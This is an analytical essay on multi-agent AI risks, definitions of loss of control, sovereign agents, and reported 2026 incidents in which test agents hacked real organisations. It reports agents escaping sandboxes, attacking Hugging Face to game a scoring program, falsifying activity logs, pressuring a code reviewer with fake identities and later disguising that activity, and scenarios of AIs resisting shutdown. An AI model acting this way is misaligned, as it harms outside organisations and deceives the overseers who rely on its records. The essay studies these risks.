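*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) lists six ways operators lose control of agents. An agent may misread an instruction, accept a correction without really changing course, or trust its own assessment over the operator's. Its small steps may add up to something irreversible, or the operator's picture of what it is doing may go out of date. The sixth, "cascade severance", needs several agents. One agent behaves oddly, perhaps because an attacker has tampered with it, and the others become defensive and harder to correct. This makes them look odd too, so their neighbours become defensive. Each response is reasonable on its own, but eventually the operator can't direct the group.

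Sahoo proposes that agents should report odd behaviour to their operators rather than defend themselves against it. The idea is sensible but untested. The cascade does not occur even in Sahoo's invented scenario with eight drones, where the score for how many still respond and behave consistently stays at its maximum.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company told three copies of a Claude model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models tested soon treated the other agents as deliberately obstructive and began to sabotage them. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The conflict arose from three incompatible instructions, which any three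 departments of a port could issue by accident.

### One fault in a hundred copies

Systems can also fail together because they share a component, such as an AI model, even if no fault spreads from one to another. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.

Suppose 100 ports each have an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems are independent, an average of one fails each day, and more than five fail on about one day in 2,000. If they are copies of one model with the same fault, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together on one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days. A rescue team that could help five ports at once would be overwhelmed about once every five years with independent systems, and three or four times a year with copies.

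A test that measures only the average failure rate can't distinguish these situations. The difference also affects whether a backup helps. With an independent backup that is equally reliable, a port would lose both systems on one day in 10,000. If the backup were another copy of the same model, the port would lose both on one day in 100, as often as it would lose a single system with no backup.

Anthropic found that copies of a model can be surprisingly alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. They all sent requests constantly, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Agents in real deployments receive different instructions and inputs, so Anthropic expects them to vary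 more than this, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

Hammond and colleagues think shared faults will be common because many agents will run on a few similar models. Even rival models may overlap in their training data, so buying from two companies doesn't guarantee that the models will fail independently. They recommend using a mix of models and introducing updates gradually. If five of the 100 ports received a faulty update first, the rescue team could cope, and the other 95 would have a reason to delay it. Organisations that use no AI face the same problem when they share services, as large outages have shown.

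### Teams of agents

Copies of one model can also work together on a single job, and may then behave differently from one copy working alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported that teams of individually aligned agents could achieve more but also act less ethically. Later that year, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the reason in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, and repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

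One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 artificial patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the program on 100 more, 28 of them for patients with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents had to decide what to give up, because no program could meet both targets. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, and even with no false alarms, treating 27 and discharging 73 costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

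Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did, but the gap varied widely between models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which meant missing about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only five with Opus 4.1 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A buyer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

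Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for somebody else. The programmers mostly kept to their own modules. The teams were less likely than single agents to run the whole program on real data, to notice the harm, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the gap on the sepsis job. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

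Agents are normally supposed to stick to their assigned tasks, so this problem is hard to fix by training each agent to obey more closely. Giving the agents a group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work, even when told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to put one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This worked well in most cases, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender. All the teams used Claude models, so other companies' models might respond differently.

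Those agents had a common goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user and shared a resource. It used 77 scenarios in four settings to compare one agent acting for everyone with a team that had a separate agent for each user. The table gives the results for two models in three of the settings, with agents that could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them got a new one.

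| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the computing setting, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action during a run in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead acted too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The group usually scored higher in runs with this interference, so a port that judged its agents only by total throughput might miss that some of its customers had lost control of their own work.

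In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or made a booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, another agent sent a message about the request to the agent that completed the transaction, but the message reached that agent's input in time in only 47–67%. This is tight coupling on a small scale, since the transaction went through before the message could arrive.

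Paliskara and colleagues loosened the coupling by blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 runs with this block, the agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed. Letting only one lead agent place the order produced 47%, no better than an unchanged rerun. In the computing setting, however, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value helped a great deal, and teams of four and eight with such a lead beat the single agent.

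A single agent for everyone is therefore not always best. If it fails, it fails for every user at once, a risk these experiments did not measure. It also needs somebody with authority over all the users, which rival shipping lines don't have. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework, prepared for the Australian government, on agents that work across organisational boundaries like these.

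### When connections make a system safer

If a port's systems were not connected, a failure in one could not spread to the others, but no system could catch another's mistake or take over when another failed. If three agents judge independently whether a berth is deep enough, and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right 90% of the time, the same as a single agent.

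Niu and colleagues model both the accuracy that agents gain by voting with their neighbours and the danger that errors cascade. In a network of 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. At one level of susceptibility to errors, a network in which every agent has between 16 and 24 neighbours meets this target without letting errors multiply. If agents are twice as susceptible, no network can meet the target and also keep errors from multiplying. The calculation assumes that agents judge independently, so it is too optimistic for copies of one model.

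Some experimental evidence supports the optimists. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws, share what they found on a forum and check each other's results. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. Much of that difference arose because the collaborating agents used about four times as much computing and searched more widely. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, the cost per flaw was similar. But only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so a company that used both methods would have found far more than with the separate agents alone.

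Connected agents can also do better than a single agent once someone has found out why they fail. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on relevant information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the single agents in the table. This shows that the gap was not an inevitable result of using several agents, though it doesn't show that teams are better in general, because only the teams received the new instructions.

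Groups of agents make poorer use of information that only one member has than of information they all share. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. All four agents received facts that favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts were scattered among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Adding a checker helps little if the group decides before hearing from the checker or ignores what it reports.

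The case for connecting systems is therefore strongest when they make different mistakes, the connection leaves time for a check, and someone has the authority to act on the result. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the model monitoring an agent should come from a different family of models, partly because some agents coordinated without permission in 2026. Spare capacity also has to differ from the system it backs up. The harbour master's radio is a good backup because it doesn't depend on the agents' model or their cloud provider.

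## Degrees of lost control and the chance of recovery

People use "loss of control" for failures that differ widely in severity and in the chance of recovery. If every AI agent in a port fails on the same morning, the harbour master can bring the ships in by radio and have the agents running again that afternoon. The same fault could close the port for months if it has sold its radios and nobody on the staff still knows the channel. The phrase is also used for a machine that resists every attempt to stop it, and for the extinction of humanity.

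In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed meaning of "loss of control" in writing about AI, although laws in California and the EU already attach duties to the term. They therefore looked at other fields and found that older industries are no stricter. Official documents use the phrase for a skidding car, an aircraft off its flight path and a missing radioactive source.

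### What the definitions require

The first *International AI Safety Report* describes scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's Code of Practice, which guides developers of general-purpose models in complying with the AI Act, covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. A 2025 report on emergency preparedness by RAND, an American research institute, uses "loss of control" for cases where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences.

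| Definition | Must the loss be irreversible? | Must the AI resist? | Must something bad follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Not strictly, but there must be no clear way back | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | No |
| RAND | No | No | Yes |

None of the three requires the AI to resist anyone. The Code mentions behaviours such as resisting changes to a system's goals only among the things that could lead to a loss of control. A system can also get out of control because nobody can work out quickly enough what it is doing.

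The definitions differ more over recovery. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this case, because the company could not reliably direct the system. The safety report's definition excludes it, because regaining control was easy. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such small cases, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. That is probably the right reading of the law. But the company did lose some control in the ordinary sense, because it failed to achieve the attainable goal of keeping its database.

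The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. It proposes watching for this state with the warning methods that intelligence agencies use.

All four definitions leave out time. At five past nine the harbour master may see no way to stop her agents, and by noon an engineer may have found one. If "no clear path" means that nobody can currently see a path, control was lost and then regained. If it means that no path exists, nobody could have known at five past nine whether the definition applied. An official who has to declare an emergency needs the first meaning, because it may be too late to act by the time anyone can be sure that no path exists.

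### Losing control with and without a struggle

Loss of control is *active* when the AI system undermines human direction, and *passive* when people hand over decisions that become too fast, complex or opaque to supervise. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* attributes passive loss to excessive trust, complexity and competitive pressure. It also notes that a loss of control can be local and reversible or systemic and irreversible.

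A 2025 scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux illustrates active loss of control. An AI cybersecurity system works so well that American banks, hospitals and government offices all adopt it. Its only goal is perfect security, but it comes to treat human delay as a security risk, so it locks administrators out and responds to shutdown attempts as attacks. People eventually take the affected networks offline, but recovery is slow because few staff can help and they cannot access their records.

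Another of their scenarios starts with a passive loss of control. American utilities hand over more and more of the power grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. At first the utilities could still take the grid back, and only the trouble of doing so stops them. The loss becomes active later, when blackouts spread and some of the systems block human intervention altogether.

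These stories show why recovery differs between the two kinds of loss, but they are not evidence of how likely either one is. In an active loss, people need a way to cut the system off that the system cannot reach. In a passive loss, the off switch may work perfectly, but the port can't use it without stopping the ships too. A few people who can still run the port by hand would help in that case, but better locks would not.

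### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues sort losses along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from doing anything further and halting whatever it has already set going. They distinguish three degrees:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. They put the wiped database here, along with an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
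- A *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can do it, perhaps at great cost.
- A *strict* loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion in economic damage. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the highest economic threshold in a 2011 US government assessment of national risks.

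To see what other writers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. They turned each estimate into a score from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

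so $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. The scores below follow from this formula and their cost estimates.

| Imagined outcome | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a bounded loss | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI system steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | 64 |
| The security system paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI's help | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
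| People shut down an automated economy they depend on | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The estimates are very rough. For the paralysed infrastructure, Stix and colleagues estimated what two hurricanes would each have cost if they had hit the whole United States as hard as they hit the places in their path. The result was $1.28 trillion for Hurricane Sandy and $25.4 trillion for Hurricane Maria, which cost Puerto Rico 87% of a year's output, and they used the average of the two. The logarithmic scale compresses this twentyfold range to between 82 and 91. It also puts extinction just ten points above the loss of an automated economy. The figure for extinction averages the world's total wealth with an older estimate that values each life at $50,000.

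A bigger problem for anyone interested in recovery is that Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence. The published scenarios give too little information about how long the harm lasts, so they gave each scenario the same score for severity and persistence, which puts all 12 on one diagonal line. They disclose this and call for research on cases where severity and persistence differ. Their graph cannot show whether severe losses are hard to reverse, because it would look the same even if every severe loss were over in a day.

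The 12 scenarios also reflect what people choose to write about, and stories about small mishaps are seldom published as warnings. Extinction may be overrepresented because it is easy to put a price on. Stix and colleagues infer from the empty lower part of the graph that experts do not use "loss of control" for minor events. That is a fair inference about usage, but the graph does not show how often losses of control of any size will happen, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate this.

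Even a good measure of persistence would cover only part of recovery. Stix and colleagues compare ending a loss of control to stopping a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't pick up those that have already fallen. If an agent wrongly sends 300 lorries to the port, the authority has to stop the agent, turn back the lorries on the road and then clear up the week's deliveries. Their measure of persistence includes the first two tasks but not the third. The costs also depend on where the agent works. A fault that costs a port $1 million might cost a national grid $2 billion. It would count as a deviation at the port and a bounded loss at the grid, even if engineers found it equally hard to stop in both.

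### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues go on to argue that society will probably face a bounded or strict loss of control in the end. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, including in ways that could help them escape human control.
2. Companies and states will want to use them in more dangerous places, with wider access and permissions, because it pays to do so.
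3. Some system will therefore come to have, or be able to get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. Stix and colleagues call this a *state of vulnerability*.
4. The trigger is a malfunction. This can be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", where the system's goals are fine but it goes wrong anyway.
5. Researchers may not solve alignment. Even if they do, nobody can show in advance that a system will never have a pure malfunction.
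6. Each new system, and each change in what a system can do or where it works, gives a malfunction another chance.
7. So it is "highly unlikely" that society would never encounter a threat of this kind.

The first two premises look strong in late 2026, when a large company can find always-on agents enabled by default in the software it pays for. The fifth is also hard to deny. As an example of a pure malfunction, Stix and colleagues describe how OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3 responded to one rare string of letters. When asked what the string referred to, a model explained the word "distribute". Nobody had planned this or would have thought to test for it.

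But it didn't hurt anyone either, which points to a gap in the argument. The argument needs malfunctions that are both unavoidable and sufficient to cause a disaster. If any malfunction would be sufficient, the third premise implies that society will build something so fragile that one misread word could bring it down. Greater capability and wider permissions don't establish that. If only a rare kind of malfunction would be sufficient, the fifth premise would have to establish that this kind is unavoidable, but it establishes only that some malfunction is.

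Suppose 1,000 AI systems work in dangerous positions, each malfunctions once a year, and the malfunctions are independent. If safeguards fail to contain one malfunction in 10,000, there will be a serious loss of control every ten years on average, and the chance of at least one in 50 years is over 99%. If safeguards fail to contain one in a million, the chance over 50 years is about 5%, even though the systems malfunction just as often. Aircraft parts malfunction every day, but few of those faults cause a crash, because designers expect them and passengers' safety does not depend on any single part. No one yet knows whether a port or a power grid can be protected in the same way against a general-purpose AI system, and this would be harder if many of the systems were copies that fail together.

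The conclusion Stix and colleagues draw also shifts. They write at one point that society will probably encounter a loss-of-control *threat*, and at another that it will face a loss-of-control *outcome*. Between the two is a state they call suspended loss of control, where safeguards hold a dangerous system back for as long as they work. A society could therefore live with the threat for a century and never suffer the outcome. Stix and colleagues cite the precautionary principle to justify assuming the worse case. The principle is a good reason to prepare, which is what most of their report is about, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely.

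The argument may be too optimistic in treating a malfunction as necessary for loss of control, which implies that a world where every system worked as intended would be safe. Even in that world, grid operators could lose control by forgetting how to run a grid themselves.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control without any malfunction. It starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, so they have to offer wages that people will accept. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they can't ignore all of them at once. This dependence reinforces the explicit control that people have through votes and consumer choices.

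As AI systems take over more of the work, institutions depend on people less. A company can replace its staff, a government can raise its revenue from automated companies, and AI systems can produce most of what people read and watch. Each change makes the others easier, since a company that needs few workers still has money to influence laws and opinions. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever seizes anything or disobeys its owner. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) lists this gradual disempowerment among three pressing risks from agents.

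Stix and colleagues left gradual disempowerment out of their taxonomy because its outcome was too uncertain for their method. Two of their four extinction cases come from arguments by Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith about permanent disempowerment. The taxonomy counts these as extinction because Dung considers extinction the most likely form of such disempowerment and Carlsmith calls it a salient one. The graph therefore doesn't include a world where people live comfortably but decide nothing.

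Recovery would first require people who can do the work. Suppose the port employs 40 traffic officers when it deploys its agents, and 15% of the remaining officers leave each year without being replaced. After ten years, eight are left. The board still has the legal right to switch off the agents, and the shutdown would work, but eight officers are too few to bring in the ships.

Recovery would also require many institutions to act together. A port that alone returned to human traffic officers would have to charge more and would lose ships to the port down the coast. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 story of a largely automated economy ends with humanity facing this kind of problem as it tries to agree when and how to stop that economy. In their best case, people succeed and then endure decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of such dislocation at $16.7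 trillion by applying the 15% fall in world output during the first three years of the Great Depression to today's economy. They consider that figure very conservative because it covers three years rather than decades. If it is even roughly right, people might reasonably prefer to leave the machines running, and each year of delay would probably raise the cost of stopping them.

Sceptics can point out that people often keep their influence after they stop being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in most rich countries spend a great deal on them because they vote. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would take decades to transform the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt. Lee's objection also applies here. Humanity never had a body that could set goals for the economy, so it is unclear what it would be losing.

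The last objection is the weakest. Even if no one speaks for humanity, a docker who can strike has some influence over the port, and he loses it when the port no longer needs dockers. The pensioners are a better counterexample, but they live in states that still need everyone else, including workers who expect to grow old. Oil-rich states come closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, because their governments need little tax from their citizens. Several pay generous benefits and allow their citizens little say. This suggests people could stay well off for a long time after losing control, which would make them less likely to try to regain it.

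### Agents with no one to switch them off

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) concerns a more direct danger, AI agents that operate outside human control. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (2026), a blog post by the AI agent Hermes, the report calls such an agent *persistent* if it still pursues a fixed task and *sovereign* if it pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) draws the same contrast between agents that go rogue on a task and agents that never stop.

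According to Hermes, minimal sovereignty requires an AI system to be able to keep itself running and change its own goals. The expanded form adds five abilities: gathering resources, replicating, coordinating with other agents, resisting shutdown and improving itself. A system can therefore have minimal sovereignty without being able to resist shutdown.

An agent can go rogue without being sovereign. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on AI policy, describes a 2026 case in which agents under test at OpenAI reached the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's approval. The model's weights never left OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have cut the power if everything else had failed. Cutting the power in one place would not stop a sovereign agent.

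*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the same term differently. It studies agents on decentralised networks, where no company or administrator can override what runs. These agents get their independence from the network, so even a simple one with no interest in surviving would be very hard to stop.

To recover from a sovereign agent that had spread, people would have to find its copies, but they might not have to find them all at once. Suppose 200 copies are running and each sweep finds and stops any given copy with a probability of 95%. The chance of getting all 200 in one sweep is about one in 28,500. On average ten survive. If each survivor makes one more copy before the next sweep, that sweep faces 20 and leaves one. In general, the number falls over repeated sweeps as long as

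g(1 − f) < 1,

where f is the share that each sweep stops and g is the factor by which the survivors multiply before the next one. At f = 0.95, they would have to multiply twentyfold to keep their numbers up. But if they became better at hiding and f fell to 0.4, then doubling would be enough for them to grow, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Existing kill switches mostly help while an agent still has an operator. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a whole company's account, and block the credentials the agent needs. A 2024 CNAS proposal for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation would reach further. Such chips could deprive an agent of computing power wherever it was, provided it had no access to older chips, but CNAS accepts that current versions would need hardening against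 attempts to bypass them.

The response to Conficker, a computer worm that spread in 2008 and 2009, is an encouraging precedent, and Hermes reports that CNAS takes it as a model. Companies and researchers worked together and largely prevented the worm's makers from commanding the computers it had infected. They regained control of what mattered without removing the worm, which stayed on millions of computers for years. The precedent is limited, however, because Conficker could not rewrite its own goals.

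Money also limits how fast agents could multiply. Most software costs almost nothing to copy and run, but a leading AI model needs a lot of expensive computing power. Hyperdimensional expects competition among agents to push the pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence level, so there may be few sovereign agents, or many of them may turn to crime. It still considers their arrival inevitable, partly because some well-resourced people have told its author that they intend to release such agents. Such plans suggest that someone will try, but they are weaker evidence that the agents would survive for long. None of the incidents Hermes mentions involved an agent with an open-ended goal of survival.

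Hyperdimensional also doubts that sovereign agents must be enemies. It opposes a complete ban, arguing that this would drive even lawful agents into crime. It would rather give every agent a traceable identity, so that people could refuse to deal with criminal agents and freeze their assets. It considers human extinction unlikely but accepts that a genuine loss of control is possible. Under this proposal, recovery would not require shutting the agent down. For example, if a sovereign agent paid for its computing by translating cargo documents for a port authority, the authority could stop sending it documents even though it could not switch the agent off.

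## What tests and incidents show about current systems

No one has yet had to freeze the assets of a sovereign AI agent. But between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute all disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders' computers without permission during tests. The agents had been given hacking exercises, which testers use to assess how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands.

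### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The largest known incident hit Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. The models, running as agents, were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI writes in its technical report that they reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its dataset servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds.

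Hugging Face noticed the agents' activity before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents on 13 July and announced on 16 July that it had contained an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face on 20 July that this activity was probably connected to the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI's staff had missed several chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking tests, but the people on call let the tests continue. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI was fairly good at detecting problems but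 worse at deciding what to do about them, partly because the managers responsible did not know how much the agents were communicating.

OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, although they wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task.

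Many of these agents had been trying to solve exercises that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They soon worked out the expected answers but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that program. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

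METR also found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 records of their own activity. The trials were small, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scoring program rather than people, but human investigators rely on the same records.

OpenAI set the period the review covered, and the agreed questions left out the company's safeguards, the earlier incidents and the role of training. The reviewers couldn't query the research model that led the attack. They also relied heavily on AI models to read the records, and one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the reviewers don't believe Sol deceived them but can't confirm that. In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company had dictated the review's terms.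 METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and it states that OpenAI removed nothing important without saying so. The main facts seem reliable because the victim, the developer and the reviewers each published an account.

In September, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about another message board. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (Reuters, 2026) identified more than ten other websites that the agents had used, although this use did not amount to hacking. By the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). In the worst of these, OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached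 an Australian government website. Most of the others had caused no known harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

### One testing company, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a connection open.

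In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, downloading user data and deleting records. In another run, harmful code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database. In the remaining run, an unreleased model broke into a company's application and stopped after it realised its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

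Anthropic's first search had missed some records. In August it found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company's systems during a test, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). On 18 September, Google said that its Gemini model had entered three companies' websites in May and stopped once it determined that they were real, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google also said that the incidents did no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment.

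Irregular had tested models for all of these developers, including OpenAI in a separate case from the Hugging Face intrusion. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes the cases its customers disclosed to one underlying error. An invented company in an exercise had the same name as a real web domain, and the test environment had unintended internet access. Irregular says such cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Because four rival developers used the same tester for their safety work, one mistake caused a common-mode failure. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that Irregular had told the developers in late July, but they informed the public separately over seven weeks, and the cases initially looked like several unrelated breakouts.

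### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the government, had deliberately given its agents internet access. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The unwanted activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch these runs in real time.

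AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but the reviewer refused it. The agent used invented identities to pressure the reviewer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

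AISI found no resulting harm, but it writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It had not told the agents to leave strangers alone because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to be aligned.

### What the rates mean

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions.

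| Source | Models | Runs | Runs with an incident | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| AISI | Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Anthropic, July review | Several Claude models | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |

AISI's samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 and from under 0.1% to about 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 50. That would be fairly good evidence of a difference if the runs were independent, as the calculation assumes, but they were not. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so one bad run may have led to others.

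AISI's rate for Mythos 5 is almost 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the two organisations tested and counted.

Every AISI agent had internet access. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude might have had it, and many of those runs may not have. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had access, the same six cases would give a rate of 0.6%. AISI also counted failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only cases where a model got into someone's system.

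The choice of tests matters just as much. AISI published figures only for the one challenge that had set off an alarm. If it had also run 99 challenges of the same size without incident, the combined rate would be ten in 12,200, or 0.08%. AISI is now auditing its past tests, which may provide a better denominator. Anthropic's review covered a much wider range of tests, most of which gave no cause for alarm.

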